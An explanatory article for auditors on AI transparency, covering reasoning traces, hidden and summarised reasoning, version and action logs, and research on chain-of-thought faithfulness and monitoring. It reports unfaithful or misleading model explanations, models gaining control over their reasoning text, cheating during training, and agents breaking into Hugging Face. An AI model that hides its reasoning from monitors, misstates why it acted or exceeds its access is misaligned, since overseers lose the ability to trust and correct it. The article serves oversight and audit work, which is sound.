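# Telling real AI transparency from marketing: reasoning traces, version history, action logs and training changes

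## What does an auditor need to see in an AI system?

AI transparency is the practice of telling people what an AI system consists of, how its makers built it, what it has done and why. These people may be users, regulators, investors or staff at an organisation that has bought the system and must answer for its mistakes. They do not all need the same information. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) distinguish between openness towards an individual user of an application, openness towards a business that deploys a system, and a company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

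An auditor needs evidence, and many AI products provide too little of it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic and independent evaluation based on evidence. Vendors (the companies that supply AI models, or products built on them) often present reasoning traces, the text shown on screen as the model's reasoning, as proof that a system is transparent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. At the end of 2025, ten gave detailed traces of the agent's actions along with visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. The survey covers only what companies say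 in public, so some may keep better records than they advertise.

### The parts of a purchased system

"AI" on an invoice stands for several components, and often several companies made them.

The core of an AI system is a model, a very large network of simple processing units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, which engineers call weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network learns from enormous amounts of text and other data over weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. Post-training takes far less computing power than pre-training, but it has a large effect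 on how the finished model behaves, including how readily it goes along with a customer's request.

A model cannot issue a refund by itself. It needs a harness, the software that feeds the model its context and runs its tools. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a search of the order database or a bank transfer. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is all the code, configuration and execution logic outside the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and repeats the cycle. It also notes that the field has no single definition of "harness".

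Both papers count the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, as part of this outer layer. An auditor does better to treat it separately, because it is often written by a different company from the one that wrote the code. A line in it might tell the agent to pass any refund above a certain sum to a manager. There are also settings, which control how much the model may write, how varied its answers may be and, in some products, which model handles each part of a task. Two models could therefore handle one refund without the buyer knowing.

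Who controls these parts depends on the product. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, and it can see the setting in which the agent works. Control is divided in HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents. HubSpot runs the platform, which automatically selects a model from OpenAI's range, while the business customer fills in prompt templates and decides which actions need a person's approval. Staufer and colleagues call this sort of agent a joint product of platform and customer, and they note that neither party fully controls or sees what the other put in. Such dependence is normal. Nearly all of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, regardless of which company sells the agent.

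The parts of an AI system also keep changing after it is sold. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, point out that model developers update weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, while the organisations that deploy the models alter their own prompts and document collections. The system a regulator inspects may therefore not be the one running a week later. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) tested agents that respond to challenges in online forums and found that the model version, the system-prompt policy and the choice of provider each changed how the same agent responded to the same content. The version a provider serves can change from one call to the next, so an auditor who repeats a request to the same product a month after an error may well be testing a different system.

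### The refund of 3 March

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. On 3 March the agent pays 4,200 euros to the wrong customer. In its reasoning trace, the agent states that it checked the order number.

At this point the retailer has some transparency and something that looks like an explanation, but it may not have anything it can audit. Transparency, explanation and auditability are worth distinguishing because sales material tends to treat them as the same thing.

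NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. The trace on the retailer's screen clearly qualifies. Explainability means that the system comes with an account of how or why it reached a result. (NIST uses "explainability" for the how and "interpretability" for the why, but most vendors ignore the difference, and a reasoning trace appears to offer some of each.) The trace also looks like an explanation, because it describes the agent checking the order number and then paying.

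Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of a system to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against a standard set in advance, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. Suppose the refund agent displayed no reasoning, but the retailer had a complete log of every database query and transfer. The retailer could still find out where the money went and whether the agent had looked up the order. If it had pages of fluent reasoning and no log, it could read about a check but couldn't tell whether the check took place. Verma and colleagues do count transparency and explanation as aids to an audit, but an audit also needs documentation, traceable data and access to logs.

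Social media companies faced a similar problem after they began publishing transparency reports around 2010. Critics complained that the companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to validate the contents. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) largely accepts this complaint and warns that such transparency can end up "performative and unverifiable".

How much weight should the sentence about the order number carry, then? Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a scale for such questions, which grades a record by who could have altered it without anyone noticing:

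- Grade 0 is the agent's own narrative.
- Grade 1 is a log under the vendor's control. The agent can no longer tamper with it undetected, but the vendor still can, and so can whoever operates the system.
- Grade 2 adds digital signatures and an outside witness, so that later changes come to light.
- Grade 3 adds secured computing that also stops the vendor from fabricating the record in the first place.

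The retailer's sentence is grade 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that writes a monthly report on its own exceptions. If an operator later rewrites the exception log, readers of the report can't find out, because nothing links it to the actual events. They claim that most dashboards today provide this level of transparency. They give no count to support this, and their paper consists of an argument and a mathematical model, so the claim is best read as informed opinion. The scale doesn't depend on it.

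The grading scheme's inventors openly state that a grade tells an auditor who could have altered a record, but not what the record covers. A payment log that nobody could forge might still leave out which model was running. The retailer therefore has to ask several separate questions and consult a different record for each.

The retailer can't tell which version ran from the product's name, because the name can stay the same while the parts beneath it change. It needs a version history, a dated list of every change to the model, the system prompt, the harness and the settings. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a similar inquiry at a bank whose mortgage assistant has steered a customer towards an unsuitable loan. The bank's reviewers have to establish which version of the model was serving that channel at the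 time, which prompt templates and settings were active, how the bank had configured the gradual rollout, and who had authorised any emergency fixes. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many real deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. With records like that, the retailer could spend weeks identifying the version before it began to examine the payment.

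To find out what the agent did, the retailer needs an action log, which software writes as the agent works, with an entry for each operation. The log for 3 March would contain any query to the order database, the order number the agent sent, the customer record that came back and the account that received the money. Exactly the same text could have appeared on the screen in any of three cases. The agent may not have queried the database at all. It may have received the right customer record and then paid a different account. Or the retailer's own database may have had the wrong customer under that order number, in which case the sentence in the trace is true and the fault lies outside the AI.

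An auditor needs a record of training changes that covers what the developer trained the model on, what the training was for, and how the model performed in tests before release. Suppose the version history shows that a new version of the model went live the week before the payment. The retailer then knows that the model changed, but not how. The new round of post-training may have made the model quicker to grant refunds, or it may have improved its Portuguese. Ojewale and colleagues would have companies link each training run to a particular version of the dataset, the human feedback that went into it and the approvals behind it. Even a record that good would only identify a possible cause. To show that the change led to the payment, somebody would have to run the old and new versions on the same request, probably many times.

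The reasoning trace bears directly on only one question, why the agent chose this customer, and it is disputed how faithfully such traces report what produced a decision. The trace still gives the investigator an order number to start from. If the log then shows no query to the order database, that mismatch is itself a finding, but the retailer can discover it only if it has the log.

Ojewale and colleagues observe that no single organisation controls the whole life of a language model, and the records are dispersed as a result. Chaturvedi and colleagues identify the records that others can use to hold each party to account. The model developer has evaluation reports and a model card (a published summary of the model), a company that adapts the model has fine-tuning records, the application developer has application logs, and the deploying organisation has an audit trail of its own decisions.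 Their scheme does not include reasoning traces, but whoever runs the model has these first, and the buyer sees only what the product displays. For the retailer that lost the 4,200 euros, this means other organisations probably hold most of what it needs.

| Record | Question it answers | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Which version ran? | The model developer for the model; the product's vendor for the harness and settings; the buyer for any instructions it wrote itself |
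| Action log | What did it do? | Whoever runs the harness, usually the product's vendor; the buyer's own order and payment systems hold matching entries |
| Record of training changes | What had changed in its training? | The model developer, or the company that fine-tuned the model |
| Reasoning trace | Why did it choose this? (in part, at best) | The company that runs the model; the buyer sees what the product displays |

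## Where does the reasoning text on the screen come from?

The model that paid out the 4,200 euros may not have written the sentence about the order number. Most such agents run on Claude, GPT or Gemini models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not give ordinary customers the text these models produce while they work. They return a summary of it or nothing readable. The sentence's value as evidence depends on the steps between the model and the screen.

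### From the model to the screen

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* (November 2026 version) describes how Claude restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons the paths that fail. This unedited text is called the raw chain of thought. OpenAI tells developers to expect it to run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that vendors charge for.

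A summariser then condenses the text. Anthropic uses a different model for this, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so it can't correct mistakes in it. OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. The model's answer is one short sentence, but the summary is a paragraph long and mentions adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known. The summary is in the first person, so a reader who didn't know about the summariser would naturally take it for the model's own words.

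Some of the text may not be reasoning. Several recent Claude models write progress updates between tool calls, such as "Checked the order number, now issuing the refund." Anthropic describes these updates as notes for the person watching the agent. If a developer has asked for summaries, a summarized progress update arrives in the same kind of block as summarized reasoning, and the developer can't tell the two apart.

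The vendor does send the full reasoning text to the customer's software, but in encrypted form. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer's account of a weekend spent experimenting with these systems, explains why. The vendor's server doesn't always store a conversation between requests, so the customer's software has to send the history back each time. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue, and encryption lets the vendor send that reasoning in a form the customer can't read or alter.

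The company that runs the refund agent may therefore have the complete reasoning for 3 March in its archive but be unable to read it. Anthropic's server decrypts these blocks when the company sends them back, so Anthropic could presumably recover the text from a stored copy, as long as it still had the key. The customer and vendor should agree in the contract whether the vendor would do that in a dispute.

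A display setting determines whether the customer gets even a summary. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, Anthropic returns one by default whenever thinking is on. On Opus 4.7 and later models, the default is "omitted", and the field for the thinking text arrives empty. Anthropic's main argument for this setting is that the answer starts to appear sooner. A company that moved its agent from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 could lose its reasoning display without seeing an error message.

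### What the buyer can read and what it pays for

Developers use these models through an API, the interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI and Google provide reasoning summaries through their APIs only when the developer requests them. For its latest models, OpenAI may first require the developer's organisation to verify its identity. None of the three companies has a setting that returns the raw reasoning text.

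Open-weight models are different because their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and read everything they generate. OpenAI has both kinds of model, and its open-weight family is called gpt-oss. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks hosts that offer one common type of API to return the raw text unless the request excludes it. It adds that its own hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being". A buyer can read the raw text only if it runs the model itself or uses a host that passes the text on. A vendor that builds a product on an open-weight model can still choose not to show customers any of the reasoning text.

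| Model and date of documentation | Returned by default | Available on request | Raw text | Does the buyer pay for reasoning it can't read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic, November 2026) | Opus 4.7 and later: an empty text field and an encrypted copy. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier: a summary and an encrypted copy, when thinking is on | A summary; on some models, progress updates alone (in beta) | No display setting returns it | Yes, for the full length of the raw text |
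| Hosted GPT models (OpenAI, November 2026) | The answer and a count of reasoning tokens; also an encrypted copy if OpenAI is not storing the response | A summary, on models that support it, sometimes after verification | Not available through the API | Yes, at the price of output tokens |
| Gemini (Google, September 2026) | The answer and a count of thinking tokens, often with an encrypted signature | A summary | Not available through the API | Yes, for the full length of the raw text |
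| gpt-oss, run by the buyer or a host (OpenAI, undated) | The raw text, where the host follows OpenAI's convention | A response without it | The operator can read it | The operator bears the computing cost and can read what it paid for |

These arrangements change quickly. In the June 2026 version of the same guide, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers who used the mode without storage had to ask for the encrypted copy. By November, OpenAI was sending it automatically.

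Charges for reasoning the customer can't read can make up most of the bill for a response. A sample usage record in the June guide shows 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so the customer could have read about 14 per cent of the output it paid for. Typical ratios may be quite different. OpenAI also warns that a request can reach its token limit during the reasoning, so the customer pays but receives no visible answer. The developer Willison, in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, called Anthropic's version of this rule "frustrating". Google argues that the model has to generate the full reasoning to produce a better answer, whatever the customer sees afterwards. That is fair as far as cost goes, since the computation was done.

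All three vendors report how many tokens went on reasoning, but buyers can't count the tokens themselves. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* names the field where Claude customers can find the figure. The encrypted copy of the reasoning allows a rough check of that figure, because more reasoning makes the copy larger.

### How the raw text disappeared

OpenAI set the pattern of showing users a model-written summary in place of the raw chain of thought. It announced this policy in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), when it released an early version of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. Developers who used o1 through the API didn't get even the summary, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a critical essay on these policies. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released its R1 model with the full reasoning visible, and the feature proved very popular.

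Like DeepSeek, Anthropic at first chose to make its model's thought process visible, when it introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The Claude 4 models, released in May, showed summaries instead. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, lists full thinking output for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and summarised thinking for the Claude 4 models.

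In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that only about 5 per cent of thought processes were long enough to need a summary, and that it would display the rest in full. Customers who needed the raw text could ask the sales team for a "Developer Mode". In October 2025, Anthropic was still directing customers with a rare need for full output to its sales team. In its November 2026 guide, Anthropic no longer makes that offer and tells developers that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought". Some large customers may still have private arrangements for raw output. Several newer Claude models may also refuse requests meant to draw their internal reasoning into the answer, and the API labels such refusals "reasoning extraction".

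### The reasons for hiding it, and the replies

One motive for hiding reasoning is fear of copying. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller and cheaper model on the output of a larger one, which is easier when the vendor shows more reasoning. OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons in 2024. Willison, who was "not at all happy" with the decision, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals training on reasoning it had paid to develop (*Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). OpenAI is now more direct, and says it discards encrypted reasoning that a customer moves to a different organisation or model family as one of its safeguards against distillation. Anthropic has been vaguer. It told Axios that the summaries would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models" (*Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*,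 2025), and its guide mentions "preventing misuse" without specifying the misuse.

Distillation threatens a vendor's business, which is a good reason not to send raw reasoning to every customer by default. It is a much weaker reason to refuse one customer a single trace under contract, because distilling a model takes many examples and the retailer wants only the reasoning behind one payment.

Vendors also cite unsafe content as a reason to withhold reasoning. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, meaning text it had not trained to follow its rules for answers. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives developers no reason other than safety for supplying summaries. But a vendor can withhold a dangerous passage and still show the rest. Anthropic's API already has a separate block type for portions of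 reasoning redacted on safety grounds.

OpenAI's other reason matters more to an auditor. The company hopes to monitor the chain of thought for signs of misbehavior, such as a model manipulating its user, and argues that this works only if the model can write freely. If the public could read the text, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model to make it presentable. The model might then learn to keep signs of misbehavior out of the text while still misbehaving, and readers would learn less from it.

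This is the best of the three arguments, and it makes the raw text more valuable to an auditor, who wants the version nobody has tidied up. It is a reason not to show the text to the public, but not a reason to keep it from independent inspectors, and some outside evaluators have had access to raw traces. Business customers are a harder case because they might complain about what they read, and enough complaints would renew the pressure to tidy it up.

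*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes graduated access. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they can audit. OpenAI conceded in 2024 that its policy has disadvantages, and said it tries to compensate by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. That may help someone with a maths problem, but it would do little for the retailer, who is looking for a mistake.

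### A second step that nobody outside can check

A raw chain of thought may not reflect the true reasoning process, as Anthropic has written, and a summary adds further uncertainty because it may not match the raw text. Suppose the refund agent's raw reasoning on 3 March was "The order number returns no match. There is a recent customer with a similar name, so I'll use that account." A summariser compressing several pages might produce "Checked the order number and identified the customer." Both parts of that summary have some basis in the original, but the retailer would lose the one line that explained the payment, where the agent decided to use the account of a customer with a similar name.

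Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer can't test this because they can't see the original reasoning. The retailer could submit the same refund request again and compare the two summaries, but the model would reason afresh, so the comparison would show little about whether the first summary was accurate.

The summariser can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic warned in its October 2025 documentation that "summarization behavior is subject to change". In an OpenAI developer forum thread titled *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that summaries for the o3 model were often missing. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, said this was known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools. This matters for agents because they depend on tools. The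 reply added that OpenAI had improved the summary process for GPT-5 and planned to bring the improvements to o3. Customers would then get different reasoning text from o3, although nobody had retrained it.

In 2026, a developer posting as JD42 reported a similar fault in GPT-5.2 in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, where one of the summary settings had stopped returning any text. The reported response came from a snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model) labelled December 2025, so the fault appeared months after that date. A reply to JD42 acknowledged that OpenAI's own documents were inconsistent about that setting. A user on Google's forum reported in *Missing Gemini thought summaries* that summaries for Gemini 3 Pro Preview had suddenly stopped for requests that used to return them, though they still arrived when the user streamed the response. These are individual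 complaints and don't show how common such faults are.

A blank reasoning field is therefore hard to interpret. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists several reasons why a summary may be empty, including the developer's settings, the type of content and too little reasoning to summarise. With Claude, an empty field may only mean that nobody changed the default. The token count helps, because a response with no summary but 3,000 reasoning tokens came from a model that reasoned at length.

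## Does a reasoning trace show why the system gave its answer?

Even if the vendor hands over the raw chain of thought for 3 March, so that the retailer no longer has to trust a summariser, the text may leave out whatever made the agent pay the wrong customer. A model can write sensible steps towards an answer that it would have given anyway, or that it picked up from some other part of its instructions. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that it includes the factors that produced the answer. The answer comes from an enormous number of small, unlabelled calculations, so researchers can't look those factors up, but they can plant one of their own and see whether it appears in the trace.

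### The hint experiment

A researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question and the model answers A. The researcher then asks the same question but adds a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model answers A again, the researcher discards the case, because a hint that didn't change the answer doesn't belong in an explanation of it. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. The researcher, or more often a second model acting as judge, reads the traces from the switched cases and counts how many mention the hint.

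With 1,000 questions, the answer might change to the hinted option 200 times. If 50 of those 200 traces mention the hint, the score is 25 per cent, because it excludes the other 800 questions.

Some of the 200 switches may have nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and argues against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness. One check is to ask the original questions again without the hint. If 40 answers still change to the hinted option, the hint perhaps caused only 160 of the 200 switches. The 50 mentions would then be 31 per cent of the switches caused by the hint, assuming none of the 40 chance switches came with a mention. An uncorrected score can therefore make a model look less faithful than it is.

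*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues tried a version of this method in 2023. They reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long obsolete, then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

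In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models trained to reason before they answer. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

Later results vary widely. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) looked at questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, also small and open-weight, did so in 54.3 per cent. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported an average acknowledgement rate of 69.7 per cent, with rates ranging from 35.5 per cent for one type of hint to 79.4 per cent for another.

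The choice of judge can matter about as much as the choice of hint. *Lie to Me* tested hints that play on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Its judge model rated 53.9 per cent of the resulting traces faithful, while an automatic pipeline that searched for text patterns put the figure at 97.3 per cent. A buyer can learn very little from a vendor's faithfulness score without knowing which hints and judge were used.

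### What would count as a faithful trace?

Barez and colleagues set four conditions, including these three. Each step in the trace must be causally relevant. Suppose a trace shows the refund agent looking up the order number, finding a customer and paying that customer. The lookup fails this condition if the agent would have made the same payment after the opposite result. The conclusion must also depend causally on the reasoning. The agent would fail this condition if it had already settled on a customer with a similar name and then wrote up a lookup to match. To be complete, the trace must disclose every critical cause, though it needn't describe every internal calculation.

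The remaining condition is that the reasoning should be sound by the appropriate standards, such as logic or law. Barez and colleagues say this isn't a strict requirement, since a model may really have reasoned badly, but they go on to describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. An auditor could do without this condition, since a faithful record of bad reasoning is what the retailer hopes to find.

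Readers can easily miss that an explanation is incomplete, because it can still make sense. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method works, so a reader would have no reason to doubt that the model had used it.

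Barez and colleagues suspect that traces are unfaithful because of the design of these networks, which run many calculations in parallel while a sentence can follow only one. They concede that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models. Developers do seem able to make traces somewhat more faithful through training. Jia and colleagues changed how several small models learned from rewards, so that the models learned less from shortcuts running straight from the prompt to the answer. The models' traces then revealed their shortcuts more often.

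Researchers rely on traces more than this evidence justifies. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning, the latest from June 2025, and had GPT-4o classify how each one used it. In 21.7 per cent, the method or the safety argument would fail if the traces were unfaithful. This group included 14 of the 35 medical papers and 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems. A further 15.2 per cent presented traces to people as explanations, but their methods and safety arguments did not depend on them. GPT-4o saw only selected excerpts, so the 21.7 per cent figure is approximate. It also covers research papers, not products, but vendors' engineers read the same literature.

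### Incomplete or false?

The main objection to the hint experiment is a good one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace which omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. Any short account of a large computation has to leave things out.

The researchers first reproduced the discouraging result on three small models, where the hint test labelled at least 80 per cent of the relevant traces unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the model's answer changed. If it did, the reasoning had mattered to the answer, whether or not it mentioned the hint. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the traces labelled unfaithful passed, and in one setting 60 per cent did.

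The researchers also asked for more attempts. When the hint was the Stanford professor, one small model (Gemma 3 4B) had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 traces. The other two small models had a less than 50 per cent chance. When the hint was metadata or a visual mark beside the right option, extra attempts barely raised the small models' chance of mentioning it.

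In another test, Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor's hint but that never mentioned the hint. They gave this reasoning back to the model with the original question and no hint, and it still shifted the model's answers. The hint had therefore worked partly through the text, so the text was more than a justification invented afterwards.

Zaman and Srivastava's study also has weaknesses. The model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint found only 31 per cent of the real mentions, and only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. They repeated two of their tests on a stricter set of traces and reached the same conclusions. A smaller set of experiments on two larger models gave broadly similar results. They claim only that a trace's failure to mention the hint doesn't prove that the trace is unfaithful.

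That distinction matters for research, but it helps the retailer less, because the retailer has only one payment and one trace. If the decisive factor appears in only a few of 16 traces, the one on file probably omits it. A trace that omits the similar name helps the investigation about as little as one that misstates the reason.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make a stronger argument that explanations are faithful. They test whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next, rather than using planted hints. For example, a model might read a patient's details, decide whether the patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then guesses what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, perhaps an older one, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reports the criteria that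 the first model really uses, it should make the guesses more accurate.

Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, which gives a score of 33 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ran from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. The advantage was small, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but it appeared in all five model families. This suggests that models have some access to their own decision criteria that an outsider lacks. The main tests used explanations written for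 users, but the conclusions held when Mayne and colleagues used reasoning traces instead.

The same study found that 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was around 7 per cent for leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry straight on into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to carry straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

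Mayne and colleagues report an average result from settings where the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons and the questions had only two possible answers. Within those limits, this is good evidence that explanations carry real information. The retailer could reasonably read a few hundred traces to learn what its refund agent tends to look at. But an inquiry into 3 March needs assurance that this trace isn't among the misleading 7 per cent, which an average can't provide.

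### Reading traces to catch misconduct

A trace can be useful without being a full explanation. A reviewer who reads "the order number doesn't match, but I'll pay anyway" can spot the problem without knowing how the model works. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given behaviour by reading the chain of thought. Many researchers who doubt that traces explain answers, including Barez and colleagues, still value them for this purpose. Barez and colleagues accept that traces can help a monitor as long as some sign of bad intent appears in the text. They also take seriously the argument that hard tasks force a model to work things out in writing, which would make the text part of the computation.

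Traces have exposed models that cheat on the tasks used to train them. In a larger case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used library of AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity had it been running. The statement deserves some caution because OpenAI is judging its own safeguard.

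It is tempting to assume that a more faithful trace is easier to monitor, and that successful monitoring shows the trace to be faithful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that neither follows. They separate four properties:

- Visibility: an observer can see some reasoning text.
- Faithfulness: the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.
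- Localizability: researchers can find a compact part of the network where an intervention changes the behaviour in a predictable way.
- Monitorability: a given monitor detects a given behaviour more accurately than a simple baseline would.

The refund screen has visibility. Nobody has shown that it has any of the others.

In Li and colleagues' first case study, a monitor failed even though the reasoning had some connection to the answer. They had a model, DeepSeek-14B, check 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Inside the network, they found a pattern of activity associated with the step where the trace identifies a flaw. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen patterns. The difference is borderline statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive.

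Three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, as a jury, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. They matched the human grade 42 per cent of the time, less than the 53 per cent that a jury would have scored by always answering "correct". Across this model and two others, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A human expert with the same materials agreed with the original human grades much more often than the jury did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger jury might do better. But a buyer whose vendor promises that "a second AI reviews the reasoning" should ask how often the second AI catches a mistake that looks plausible.

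In the other case study, Li and colleagues added wrong answers to 398 factual questions and attributed them to an expert. The monitor, GPT-5.4, read the results and separated the answers swayed by these hints from the unswayed ones without error in 22 selected cases. However, every swayed answer in that set was the hinted one and every unswayed answer was correct, so anyone with the answer key could have done as well without reading the traces.

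Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism behind the behaviour failed, which may mean there isn't one or that the methods weren't good enough. About 73 per cent of the traces in the set mentioned the expert. Li and colleagues decline to call those traces faithful on that basis, because a trace can mention a hint and still misdescribe its effect.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Monitoring of this kind works only while models put their reasoning into readable words. In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five indicators so that outsiders can tell whether models still do this. They chose the five from 21 candidates and then audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish.

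| Indicator | What it would tell an outsider | Disclosure by all three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party access to raw traces and details of the model's architecture | Whether the model still needs written reasoning for complex tasks | Partial |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text matches the computation, according to several different tests | Partial |
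| Detection | What share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the trace than with the system's actions alone | Full |

Davies and Bearman are encouraged that at least one developer has reported on every indicator, but they give full marks only to uplift. A "partial" grade can mean that a company tested only one area, published the result in a research paper instead of the report that accompanies a model, or released summaries instead of raw data. The companies also define the terms differently and run mostly private tests, so a buyer can't use the figures to rank them.

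Uplift is the indicator most relevant to the retailer's problem because it measures how much more a monitor catches when it reads the reasoning than when it sees only the system's actions. If the difference is small, the trace adds little to a good action log, but if it is large, the raw text is worth negotiating for.

All three companies disclosed in 2026 that monitoring had become harder in some respect. OpenAI's statement was the plainest. Davies and Bearman quote its report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as describing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can complete many more tasks without any written reasoning. OpenAI's results also suggested that Astra's traces were less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, and that Astra had substantially more control over what appears in its reasoning.

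Press reports linked the change to a new design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI disputes those reports, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). The company says Astra does write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says it didn't intend this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that he expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

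Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos models. It reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning text than an earlier Mythos model in the most favourable test. Anthropic's internal audits still consistently find unfaithful reasoning, though Davies and Bearman say the trend is improving in the more powerful models. Google DeepMind called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", but described the reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". It judged that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for text length.

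A model that can control its reasoning text won't necessarily misuse that ability, and none of these statements shows that a deployed product is hiding anything. They are useful disclosures. OpenAI in particular published an unfavourable finding about its new model, but it also released the model. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that embarrassment alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

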